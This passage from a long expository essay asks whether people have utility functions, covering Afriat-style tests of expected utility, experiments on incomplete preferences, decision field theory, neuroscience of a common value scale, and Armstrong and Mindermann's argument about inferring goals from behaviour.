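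| | Price of heads ticket | Price of tails ticket | Heads tickets bought | Tails tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $1 | $2 | 18 | 21 |
| Round 2 | $2 | $1 | 24 | 12 |

In round 1 she could have bought 24 heads and 12 tails tickets for $48, with $12 left for more. She bought 18 heads and 21 tails instead, so she seems to prefer that combination. But in round 2 she bought 24 and 12 when she could have bought 18 and 21 for $57. No utility function that increases with the number of tickets fits both choices. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices like these fits some increasing utility function exactly when it contains no contradiction of this kind, either between two choices or in a longer cycle of choices.

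Almost everyone makes some mistakes, so Afriat also proposed a score for how serious the contradictions are. We shrink every budget by the same percentage and ignore any alternative the smaller budget would not cover. If we shrink the budgets by slightly more than 5%, the first combination is too expensive in round 2, so buying the other one no longer contradicts the choice in round 1. The score is therefore 0.95. Her choices fit some utility function if we allow that she may have wasted up to 5% of each budget, or $3.

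Her choices also violate Stochastic Dominance, because in both rounds she bought more of whichever ticket cost more. In round 2, she could have spent $48 instead of $60 by buying 12 heads tickets and 24 tails tickets, which offer the same chances of the same payments. To fit a utility function that respects Stochastic Dominance, we must allow her to waste 20% of her budget, so she scores 0.8 on this stricter test.

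In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) used this method to test all the axioms of expected utility theory together. 168 undergraduates at two University of California campuses each made 50 choices, dividing a budget between three kinds of ticket, each paying out in one of three equally likely states. The prices varied at random, and at the end the computer picked one of the 50 choices and paid the student accordingly.

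| Choices fit | Perfect score | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Some increasing utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| One that respects Stochastic Dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

A utility function in the first row only has to rank combinations of tickets. It need not weight anything by probability, so this requirement is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Only 27 students met it exactly, but most came close. The median score was 0.968, which means wasting about 3% of the budget. The median was 0.898 for Stochastic Dominance and 0.874 for expected utility.

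Students' scores were surprisingly little lower on expected utility than on Stochastic Dominance. If people mainly violated independence, as the Allais choices suggest, many would do well on Stochastic Dominance and badly on expected utility. But for 85% of the students, the gap between a perfect score and their score on Stochastic Dominance was larger than the further drop to expected utility. For 39%, there was no further drop. This was not just because the test was too easy, since when Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random but never violated Stochastic Dominance, only about a fifth scored above 0.9 on expected utility.

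Some students followed a recognisable policy. One bought nearly equal numbers of all three tickets every time, as someone who cannot bear any risk would. Another put almost everything on the cheapest ticket, as someone who cares only about the average payment would. A third student spent roughly the same amount on each kind of ticket. All three policies fit expected utility, but most students showed no pattern this clear.

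To reconcile their results with the many Allais-style experiments, Dembo and colleagues cite a review of 81 experiments that calls the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". People are most likely to choose as Allais predicted when some of the probabilities are very small or the prizes are large and hypothetical. The two kinds of experiment also differ in difficulty. Most people can see that a guaranteed million is special, but few can work out the best way to divide a budget between three tickets whose prices keep changing. Some of the money the students lost probably reflects the difficulty of the task rather than anything unusual about their preferences.

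### Gaps or cycles?

Contradictory choices could come from complete but cyclic preferences, or from incomplete ones. Using three kinds of ticket helps to separate these explanations.

Suppose a student's preferences are complete, and a few extra tickets are always enough to break a tie. If she buys combination X when combination Y costs less, she must prefer X, because otherwise she would have bought Y with a few tickets added. She will therefore never buy Y when X costs less. She can still contradict herself through a longer cycle, by choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A student with a gap in her preferences between X and Y, however, may buy X when Y costs less and Y when X costs less.

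With only two kinds of ticket, every longer cycle also contains a direct contradiction between two choices, so an experimenter cannot tell the explanations apart. With three kinds, a longer cycle can occur on its own. Yet all 141 students whose choices were inconsistent contradicted themselves directly at least once. For all but four students, removing the direct contradictions required the same cut in the budgets as removing every cycle. Theories with complete but intransitive preferences, such as those based on regret, therefore cannot explain these choices. Gaps in people's preferences can explain them, but so can mistakes and changes of mind, which also lead people to choose X in one round and Y in another.

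### When the odds are unknown

Daniel Ellsberg's paradox, from 1961, concerns unknown probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they assigned probabilities to the colours, the first preference would mean that black's probability was below a third, and the second would mean that yellow's was too. But those two probabilities must add up to two thirds. Savage's theory, which gives each agent a single set of probabilities, therefore cannot describe these people.

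*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the ticket experiment in which 154 people knew the probability of only one of the three states. Twenty of them (13.0%) made choices perfectly consistent with some utility function, and none made choices perfectly consistent with expected utility. Their scores on both tests were similar overall to those of the students who knew all the odds.

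Only 28.6% scored above 0.9 on expected utility, but 68.2% did so when the test allowed for a range of probabilities for the unknown states. This leaves more room for theories in which people dislike unknown odds. But the theory that Dembo and colleagues tested in detail scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases, so it still ranks every pair of options, whereas Bewley's model allows gaps in the ranking. Avoiding unknown odds is therefore not in itself evidence of a preferential gap.

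### Asking people whether they can rank the options

Nielsen and Rigotti looked for gaps in people's preferences by letting people report them. The 639 people in their main online experiment compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $11 if it was a verb and $9 if not, and another paid $2 if it was and $14 if not. People could rank either gamble higher, rank them equally, or answer that they did not know. The experimenters told them that a computer program would later use their answers to choose a gamble for them and would ignore any comparison where they did not know, so they had no reason to invent a preference.

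In this sample, 39% of people answered at least once that they did not know, but this answer was given in only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who gave it did so an average of 3.3 times in 50. People did not seem to confuse not knowing with indifference. When the experimenters asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know.

Most of these gaps seem to come from unsettled attitudes to risk. Of the people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. In separate groups that knew the exact odds, the figure was 37%, rising to 76% when the experimenters hid some of the payments or disguised them as complicated sums. But someone who cannot work out what a gamble pays lacks information, which is different from knowing what both options offer and being unable to weigh them.

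Nielsen and Rigotti also had their subjects make the same comparisons without the option of saying that they were indifferent or did not know. In 14% of the cases where someone had stated a strict preference, their forced choice contradicted it, and 95% of people reversed at least one preference. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that the reversals may reveal gaps in people's preferences that they are unaware of. If we count the reversals as gaps, 98% of the subjects have incomplete preferences.

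A low rate of accidental errors could produce the 95% figure, because each person stated about 45 strict preferences. If everyone had a complete ranking but answered 6.5% of the second-round comparisons wrongly by accident, about 95% of them would reverse at least one preference. The 14% rate is better evidence of how unstable the answers were, but it doesn't explain the instability.

Nielsen and Rigotti's best evidence for hidden gaps in people's preferences is that people reversed their preferences most often in the comparisons where other people said they did not know. Across comparisons, the two rates correlated at about 0.8. However, we would expect a similar correlation if everyone had a complete ranking and some comparisons were close, because close comparisons would make some people hesitate and others make mistakes.

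Estimates of how many people have gaps in their preferences also depend on how researchers ask. In experiments from the 1980s, about 10% of people were undecided when they could let the experimenter choose for them. In a 2015 experiment by Robin Cubitt and colleagues, 87% of participants were unsure at some point in a list of choices between a lottery and increasing sums of money.

### Letting people postpone the choice

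Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied choices between headsets instead of gambles. Students at St Andrews saw every possible menu of two to five headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could postpone a choice, which might cost them £1 in one experiment and 50p in another. About a third of the second group postponed at least once.

Among the students who could postpone choices, 71% were fully consistent with a single ranking in the choices they did make, compared with 57% of those who had to choose every time. Part of the difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have been consistent on the same menus, the figures were 61% and 57%.

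Grouping students by their answers to a questionnaire about indecisiveness gave clearer evidence. Among the most indecisive third, 78% were consistent when they could postpone a choice and 47% when they could not. Among the most decisive third, being able to postpone made almost no difference (72% and 70%). We would expect this if indecisive people have more gaps in their preferences and contradict themselves when they have to choose anyway.

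But people sometimes postpone a choice for reasons other than a gap in their preferences. In the first experiment, 58 students postponed at least once when the menu contained only one headset and they had nothing to compare it with. The experimenters excluded these students from the main analysis. A further experiment with money lotteries found no significant overall difference in consistency between people who could postpone and people who could not.

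In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let people choose several items from a menu so that they could express indifference. The items were pairs of gift cards worth £20, and each person saw 50 menus of two to four pairs. Of the 138 people who had to choose something every time, about 4% were fully consistent with a ranking that allowed for ties. Of the 135 who could postpone a choice at a cost of 30p, about 13% were fully consistent. The second group's having made fewer choices does not explain the difference, because random choosers would almost never have been consistent in this experiment. Of the 17 fully consistent people in the second group, 14 had postponed at least once.

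People who could not postpone were also somewhat more likely to choose everything on a menu: 71% did so at least once, compared with 60% of those who could postpone. Some of them may have selected every item because they could not decide. If so, experiments that let people express indifference but not a gap in their preferences will count some gaps as indifference.

Indifference is common as well. Among the people who had to choose, 72% approximately maximised a utility function by a lenient standard that allows up to 15 of the 50 choices to be at least partly mistaken. For 83% of those who met this standard, the best-fitting ranking included at least one tie. When an experiment makes people pick one item, a harmless choice between equally good items may therefore look like an inconsistency.

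### Letting chance decide

Someone who cannot rank two options might be happy to let chance decide. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, asked people to choose several times between a bet with unknown odds and a lottery that paid the same two sums with known odds. People could also let a random device choose for them, and about half did so more than once.

Indifference does not easily explain why people used the random device repeatedly. As the lottery's known odds improve, a person with complete preferences should switch from the bet to the lottery once, and she can be indifferent only at the switching point. She might still use the device more than once if she violated certainty independence, the principle that her ranking of two options should not change when we mix both, at the same odds, with the same sure outcome. A second experiment therefore tested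 whether people who used the device would pay a small amount for it. About half of those who used it repeatedly never would, and about a third always would.

Cettolin and Riedl concluded that the people who never paid fit Bewley's model of unsettled beliefs, while those who always paid like randomising. This distinction is reasonable but not certain. Someone who dislikes hard decisions might pay to have a coin decide, just as some of the students risked a fee to avoid choosing a headset. Some of the people who always paid could therefore have gaps in their preferences.

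### Mistakes, changing tastes or gaps

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses a simpler explanation for inconsistent choices. Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people who face the same choice repeatedly often choose differently each time. We might therefore describe a person as having complete preferences that she reports with some random error. A related theory is that her tastes change, so she has a complete ranking at any moment but not always the same one.

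Each of these theories predicts that people will sometimes reverse their choices, but their predictions differ when people don't have to choose. Someone with a complete ranking at the moment of choice has no need to say she doesn't know, and no reason to pay for a delay unless she expects to learn something. In Costa-Gomes and colleagues' first experiment, students could try out the headsets before their final choice, so those who postponed may have wanted more information. Students in the second experiment could not try them out, yet they postponed about as often. This favours gaps in people's rankings over random error as the explanation, at least for the minority who postponed.

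Sweetening could provide a stronger test. In a version Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer used in 2006, people could commit to a lottery with slightly improved prizes, commit to a slightly larger sum of money, or keep both original options open and choose a week later. As with the graduate's sweetened job offer, keeping both open suggests a gap in the person's preferences rather than indifference, although it might also mean that she expects her tastes to change during the week.

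The theory that people have incomplete preferences is also harder to refute, because it allows a person to choose either of two options that she cannot rank. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that without completeness, checking whether choices fit the theory becomes computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations. A theory that permits more choices will fit more data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. The results from the indecisive students are therefore more persuasive than the large number of reversals. If some people have gaps in their preferences, these students in particular should become more consistent when they can postpone a choice, and they did.

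### Choices between more important goals

The prizes in a money gamble are all amounts of one good that everyone wants more of. Gaps in preference between such gambles can come from unsettled beliefs or attitudes to risk, but not from a conflict between two goals. Amartya Sen distinguished gaps caused by limited information from gaps caused by unresolved conflicts of value, and we can learn very little about the second kind from experiments with money. The graduate might have an exact attitude to financial risk but no rate of exchange between patients saved and evenings of Brahms. So the 3% rate in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment is not an estimate of how often people cannot rank careers, but the experiment does show that some people report gaps even when the options are simple and differ only in money.

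Choices involving headsets and gift cards are closer to the graduate's problem, because the options differ in several ways at once. But a poor choice matters very little, so people have little reason to think hard about how to weigh the differences. With more at stake, they might resolve some of their gaps by thinking longer, or discover conflicts they had not noticed. Important choices are also hard to study with the same methods, since nobody can choose a career 50 times at different salaries.

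Economists have begun to consider preferential gaps in welfare and voting. Burone (2026) argues that people may be unable or unwilling to rank some combinations of income, health and social relations, which makes it harder to say who in a society is worst off. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, develop a test that needs only the overall share of people who chose each option, and apply it to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. Their model gives each option a lower and an upper utility for each person, which allows for people who can't compare two options. Under certain conditions, the shares can show that some people have incomplete preferences.

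Some evidence also suggests that people leave important choices to chance. In 2018 Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker reported a pattern in applications to German universities that fits a preference for letting chance decide. They attributed this preference to an aversion to responsibility, which a person could have even if they had a complete ranking of universities.

In a field experiment published in 2021, Steven Levitt had people who were struggling with decisions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, toss a virtual coin to help them decide. For important decisions, people were more likely to make a change if the coin landed on the side for change, so at least some of them had not settled what to do. These people also reported being happier six months later than those whose coin landed on the side for keeping things as they were. If the change was better for many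 of them, they may not have known what was best for them, as Donald Regan suggested about hard choices in general. They might equally have had a real conflict between happiness and something else, such as loyalty to a partner. A measure of happiness would not detect that conflict.

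## The dispute over whether a person has a utility function

In the ticket experiments, most students came close to maximising some utility function, but few did so exactly. Whether they have utility functions depends on what the phrase means. People use it to make at least four claims:

- Some function fits everything a person does.
- A fairly simple function predicts her choices well.
- A quantity in her mind or brain measures how much she wants each option and drives her choices.
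- Some function captures what she would want on reflection.

The economist Milton Friedman compared people making economic decisions to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he understood geometry but may never have studied it. In the same way, a utility function could predict a person's choices even if nothing in her head corresponds to it.

### A function that fits everything

We can easily prove that some function fits everything a person does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a simple construction. In each situation, the act she performs scores 1 and every other act scores 0, so she always gets the highest possible score. If she orders coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday, coffee scores 1 on Monday and tea scores 1 on Tuesday. The construction works just as well for someone who acts at random.

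The usual reply is that such a function predicts nothing, because we would already have to know what she will drink on Wednesday to write down the scores for Wednesday.

Describing outcomes in more detail can have the same result, as it did with the traveller's holidays. In the forum debate that followed Qiaochu Yuan's *Against utility functions* (2014), one commenter pointed out that someone can want an apple at one time and an orange at another without violating the axioms, because the axioms apply to preferences over whole histories of the world. But nobody chooses between the same two histories twice, so if we describe every outcome this finely, no series of swaps could show that a person's preferences are inconsistent.

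Sometimes a more detailed description does help. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) discusses a diner from a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa. He orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes fits both choices. Amartya Sen's explanation was that the diner infers something about the quality of the other dishes from the frog's legs. Unlike a description invented only to remove a contradiction, this explanation gives us a further prediction to test. If the diner takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen, he should also order steak when a trusted friend praises the chef, even if there are no frog's legs on the menu.

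### A function that predicts most choices

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), Kaj Sotala accepts that an enormously complicated function could in principle describe a person's preferences, but asks which model is most useful and least likely to mislead us. He quotes three complaints about utility theories from the philosopher Tim van Gelder. The theories do not explain the motives that make an outcome valuable to someone at a particular time. They treat utilities as fixed, so they cannot explain why preferences change. They also leave out deliberation, including people's hesitation and the connection between how long they think and what they choose.

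As an alternative, Sotala describes decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. Their theory starts from expected utility theory and changes it in six steps. Suppose someone must choose between A and B, whose payoffs, in units of utility, depend on which of two events occurs.

| | Event 1 (40% likely) | Event 2 (60% likely) |
|---|---|---|
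| A | +200 | −200 |
| B | −500 | +500 |

A has an expected utility of −40 and B has one of 100, so someone who maximises expected utility always chooses B. In decision field theory, a person's attention moves between the events. A looks better by 700 when she thinks about event 1, and B looks better by 700 when she thinks about event 2. She keeps a running total of these differences and chooses once one option is far enough ahead.

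Suppose 40% of her thoughts are about event 1. If a single thought is enough to decide, she chooses A 40% of the time. If she waits until one option is three thoughts ahead, she chooses A about 23% of the time and needs about eight thoughts on average. Habit can also give one option a head start. If A starts one thought ahead, she chooses it 58% of the time when she requires a lead of two, but 39% when she requires a lead of three. Deliberating longer therefore makes her more likely to choose the better option over the familiar one.

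The other changes let early or late thoughts count for more and account for the time each thought takes. They also give consequences more weight as the person gets closer to acting, and the weight of bad consequences rises faster than that of good ones. This could explain why someone agrees months ahead to give a speech and wants to cancel the night before.

The theory can predict hesitation and reversals, which a fixed utility function alone cannot. But it still starts with a fixed payoff for each outcome, which Sotala considers unrealistic. It is therefore an alternative to the view that people maximise expected utility, but not to the view that outcomes have utilities for people.

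Some commenters replied that a more complicated model is worth using only if it predicts better. They argued that microeconomics already predicts behaviour well by assuming that people choose more or less rationally. For example, it predicts that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Sotala conceded that a utility function is sometimes a useful simplification.

The fact that people buy less of a good when its price rises is weak evidence that they have utility functions. Shoppers who divided $60 between two goods at random would spend an average of $30 on each, so on average they would buy 15 units of a good at $2 and 10 units at $3. They would buy less at the higher price without maximising anything.

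Experiments that check each person's choices against one another provide better evidence. Most people in Gerasimou's experiment with gift cards came close to maximising a utility function. But a function that fits one group of choices may not fit another. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) discusses a famous game in which a host tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $1 if this happens on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third and so on. The average payment is infinite, because each possible toss adds 50 cents to it, but people will not pay even $10 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that each extra dollar matters less than the last. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth only $2. But Hayden and Niv report that a utility function which flattens quickly enough to explain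 people's choices in this game does not fit their choices in other contexts.

To test fairly whether a person has a utility function, researchers could fit one to some of the person's choices, decide in advance how many errors to allow, and then use it to predict the rest. For many people, the predictions might be accurate enough for choices between gift cards but not for choices between careers.

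### Utility as a state of mind

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts two ways to understand utilities. Mentalists, who include most philosophers, think that utilities and probabilities are psychologically real, while behaviourists, who include most economists, think that they only represent a person's preferences. If a behaviourist also defines preference as choice, then on that view we learn nothing more about the graduate's mind by finding a utility function that fits her choices.

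Different states of mind can lead to the same preferences. Suppose a farmer values a ticket that pays $10 if it rains as much as one that pays $20 if it stays dry. He may think rain is twice as likely as dry weather, or he may think they are equally likely but have twice as much use for each dollar if it rains. Both explanations predict the same choices between bets of this kind. Edward Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* develops an account of when two representations of the same preferences describe the same psychology, and finds that some pairs do not.

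Okasha argues that mentalism is better for describing how people choose, but that behaviourism is indispensable for saying how they should choose. One possible reason for the second claim is that the utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem are numbers we construct from a person's preferences. If utility is instead a strength of desire that she already has, as mentalists hold, the theorem does not show that she should maximise its average, and she might reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

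*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) defends behaviourism even for explaining everyday actions. We explain why someone drinks from a mug by saying that she wants coffee and believes the mug contains some. But the preferences in decision theory are about more specific outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning when she is not running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. People often act for good reasons without having an attitude to anything so specific. Thoma thinks utility models can still help us notice which features of the options matter to someone, and so work out her more general desires. On this view her desires are real, but she need not have combined them into a number for each outcome.

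Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that a person's preferences can be incomplete if "preferences" means her judgements about her own welfare, and intransitive if it means her choices.

For example, suppose the graduate cannot rank law and music, and keeps whatever job she has unless someone offers her one she judges better. If she works in law, she turns down music. If she works in music, she turns down a law job that pays slightly more than the first one. But if she has the first law job and someone offers her the better-paid one, she accepts. Her choices form a cycle of law over music, music over better-paid law, and better-paid law over law. No utility function over the jobs fits these choices, but she never moves to a job she considers worse. A single incomplete set of judgements, together with her habit of keeping the job she has, explains all three choices.

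### A common scale in the brain

Many neuroscientists think the brain combines desires into a single quantity. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends the view that the brain places different kinds of options on one scale that shows which are better and by how much, and that this influences choice. Sripada presents this as an empirical claim about a mechanism, so it could turn out to be false. It also doesn't imply that people satisfy the axioms, because a brain might put every option on one scale but move the options up or down with the context, making the person's choices inconsistent.

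Brain scans provide some of the evidence for a common scale. Activity in two regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rises with the expected value of what people are looking at. These regions respond to many kinds of goods, including food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and their activity predicts how people trade some of these goods against each other. Recordings from single cells also support a common scale. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task* (2024), monkeys' bids for the same amount of reward varied from trial to trial, and the responses of their dopamine neurons, which are involved in learning from rewards, varied with these bids.

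A theoretical argument for a common scale is that it makes trade-offs much simpler. To compare every pair of 20 goods directly, a brain would need 190 exchange rates, but on one scale it would need only 20 values. Even decision field theory relies on a common scale, because it adds up different kinds of advantages, such as a car's safety and its price.

Hayden and Niv doubt that the evidence shows a scale of value. Brain activity that rises with value might instead reflect attention, an intended movement or the preference itself. In an early study of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. These responses look more like the result of a comparison than an input to it. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, add that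 animals do not need this region for simple choices between rewards they have already experienced. They discuss an alternative view, that the region represents the structure of a task more generally.

Hayden and Niv also point out that a brain can learn what to do without storing a value for each option. Suppose four actions give an animal 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some learning methods end up giving the actions weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the animal always chooses the third. It gets as much juice as possible, but the weights do not show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

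People sometimes choose as though they had learned this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options was more likely to win them a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When they later chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the latter. It had been the better option in its own pair, but it should have been worse on any scale common to both pairs.

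Sripada replies that these learning methods still use a common scale while the brain is learning, because it adjusts the weights by adding up the different kinds of reward that follow each action. This is a good reply to the claim that such methods make no use of value. But if value is used only in learning, the animal may have no value for each option when it chooses. The common-scale view also becomes much harder to refute if any learning from total reward counts as evidence for it. Sripada accepts that the view would be false in any domain where strong evidence showed that people choose by fixed rules or by rankings without magnitudes.

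Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If certain cells represent value, they should respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice as they do to a single offer of 0.2 ml. Their responses should also stay the same when an experimenter changes an animal's preference without changing the reward's value, for example by showing the animal one option more often.

Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, tested something similar in people. Over three days, 14 people each made more than 900 choices between money and either one item or a pair of items, such as snacks and household goods. They had already bid for every item and pair. Each dollar they bid for an item on its own added only about 73 cents to their bid for a pair containing it.

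A computer program trained to predict the value of single items from activity in several areas of the prefrontal cortex could also predict the value of pairs, and vice versa. This supports a shared scale. But activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex matched an item's value relative to other single items, and a pair's value relative to other pairs, better than it matched the dollar amounts. On average, people bid $3.34 for a single food item and $5.96 for a pair, so a $4 item would count as better than usual and a $4 pair as worse than usual. Single items and pairs came in random order, so the brain must have changed the scale from one choice to the next.

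These results do not settle Hayden and Niv's test. People valued a pair at less than the sum of its parts, so brain activity that represented the pair's value should not equal the sum of the activity for each part either. But a scale that changes with context cannot serve as a fixed utility function unless the brain also keeps track of the changes.

Other recent work suggests that the brain keeps both general and specialised records of value. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (Dang, Antono and colleagues, 2024) reports some representations that are specific to one sense and others that are not. *Reward Bases* (2024) proposes that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and can weight these values by current needs. The first test of this model used only 19 cells from one monkey, which had to choose between juice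 and banana. If the model is right, an animal could combine its goals at each moment without a permanent rate of exchange between them.

### Preferences built at the moment of choice

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who discovered preference reversals, proposed that people construct their preferences when asked rather than looking them up in an internal list. This would explain the reversals and why irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods such as wine and chocolate.

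Someone who believes in utility functions can reply that a person's function changes, and this can be a good explanation. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues' *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) shows that data from many studies designed to produce intransitive choices fit a mixture of transitive rankings. Suppose someone's preferences look cyclic because she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. She could be switching between three transitive rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and using each a third of the time.

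This version of the reply is testable. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in the cycle, so if her choices come from a mixture of such rankings, the probabilities of the three choices can add up to at most 2. If she made each choice 80% of the time, the probabilities would add up to 2.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain her behaviour.

The reply stops being testable if the function can change in any way at any time. Hayden and Niv warn that if a person's values can depend on whatever she has just seen or chosen, we can explain any behaviour, and the concept of value adds nothing to a list of recent events. To avoid this, a theory has to specify in advance what changes the function. For example, it could predict that hunger raises the value of food by a certain amount and doesn't change the value of books.

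In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), Mandler similarly criticises behavioural economists for giving a person different preferences depending on what she owns. Suppose someone would pay only $3 for a mug but, once she owns it, would not sell it for less than $7. If we treat her as two people with different utility functions, one before she gets the mug and one after, we cannot say whether a trade made her better off. Mandler instead proposes that she has one incomplete set of preferences. She cannot rank the mug against sums between $3 and $7, so within that range she keeps whatever she has.

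This explanation is testable if the range stays fixed, because she should then always sell for $8 and never pay $8 to buy. *Choices without preferences* also explains such behaviour without assuming that preferences change, by separating how people evaluate options from how they choose when their evaluations don't settle the matter. They can keep what they have, or they can settle on an arbitrary price and keep to it, as people may do after seeing an irrelevant number. But this account would face the problem Mandler describes if it allowed a new range of acceptable prices for every choice.

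### More than one motive

A person might also have several rankings and use different ones in different situations. Two rankings are enough to explain the choices of Luce and Raiffa's diner, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who does what is most moral unless it would hurt her own interests too much, in which case she does what is best for herself. One ranking describes her moral aims and the other her self-interest.

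They propose that an explanation of this kind is worth less the more rankings it needs. They also prove that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choices among N options, provided the person picks one option from each menu. Let b be an option she does not choose when all N are available. For each of the other N − 1 options, we can make a ranking with that option first and b second. When she chooses something other than b, the ranking with that option first explains her choice. When she chooses b, some other option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing option first puts b above everything that remains.

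With only three dishes, two rankings can therefore explain any pattern of choices, so finding two that fit the diner's choices proves nothing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is also appealing because a simple rule determines when he uses each ranking. Fitting someone's choices with a small number of rankings is stronger evidence when there are many options. As the number of options, N, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. If two rankings explained someone's choices from every menu drawn from a list of 20 dishes, we would have good reason to think that they described something real about her.

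But even the smallest set of rankings that explains a person's choices may not correspond to her actual motives. Suppose someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy. If there are eight slices in all, explaining her choices takes three rankings, none of which represents politeness. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median candidate may take nearly as many rankings as there are candidates. It would be simpler to say that the voter balances two opposing motives in every election.

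In other models, a person applies her motives in a fixed order. In Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti's *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2004), she uses one motive to make a shortlist and another to choose from it. Suppose a shopper rejects any phone that costs over $150 more than another on offer, then takes the best of those that remain. The best phone costs $300, the next best $200 and the worst $100. She chooses the $300 phone over the $200 one, the $200 phone over the $100 one, and the $100 phone over the $300 one. Her choices form a cycle, although she follows the same two rules every time.

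Under this model, a person who picks the same option from each of two menus must also pick it from the combined menu. Suppose the diner would choose chicken over steak and chicken over frog's legs. The model then predicts that he will choose chicken when all three are on the menu, so ordering steak would refute it.

We can still describe someone with several motives by a single function if we add enough detail to the outcomes. The cake eater might maximise a function that values both cake and a reputation for good manners. We can test this by letting her choose a slice when nobody is watching. If she still takes the second-largest slice, and we say without other evidence that she is polite even to herself, we are only restating her choice.

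### Goals or mistakes?

A person's choices depend on what she wants and on how well she pursues it, but we observe only the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem because researchers face it when they try to teach AI systems what people want by having the systems observe human behaviour. They describe a person by a goal, which gives each act a score, and a "planner", which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any goal fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner.

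Consider a man who says he wants to give up smoking but smokes every day. At least four explanations fit everything he does.

| What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| To be healthy | He tries, but temptation often defeats him |
| To do exactly what he does | He succeeds every time |
| Nothing | He follows fixed habits, whatever his goals |
| To be unhealthy | He tries to get the opposite of what he wants, but temptation often defeats him |

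Watching him for longer would not help, because the result holds even for an observer who can predict his behaviour perfectly in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help us find the right one either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The middle two explanations in the table need little more than a description of his behaviour, which every complete explanation has to contain. The last explanation only reverses the goal and the planner of the first, so it is almost exactly as simple as the first. The first is probably more complicated than the middle two, because it has to specify how strong each temptation is and when he gives in to it.

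The results about the strange explanations assume that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly, since an artificial language could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated. They base this partly on how much detail it would take to describe a person's biases, and partly on the failure of past attempts to find a simple method.

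The best reply is that the man could still have one real goal that his behaviour partly hides. The result shows only that we cannot identify his goal from his behaviour without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and when they are acting irrationally, so they must share such assumptions. For example, most of us assume that people usually mean what they say about their goals. Asking the man about his goal doesn't avoid the problem, because speaking is also behaviour, and the last explanation in the table can account for what he says too.

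We can test the idea that a person has a hidden goal if we also commit to a theory of the mistakes he makes. Suppose we say that a smoker wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation when cigarettes are within reach. He should then smoke less if he has to order each packet a week in advance, and he might pay someone to lock his cigarettes away. If he does neither, we have some evidence against the explanation. If we invent a new kind of mistake each time a prediction fails, no behaviour could show that we were wrong about his goal.

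### What a person would want on reflection

People who accept that actual choices are inconsistent sometimes say that a person's utility function describes what she would want if she thought for long enough. Sotala mentions a version of this idea, in which the hesitation and shifting attention in decision field theory might result from limited computing power, and a utility function might describe what people would decide without those limits.

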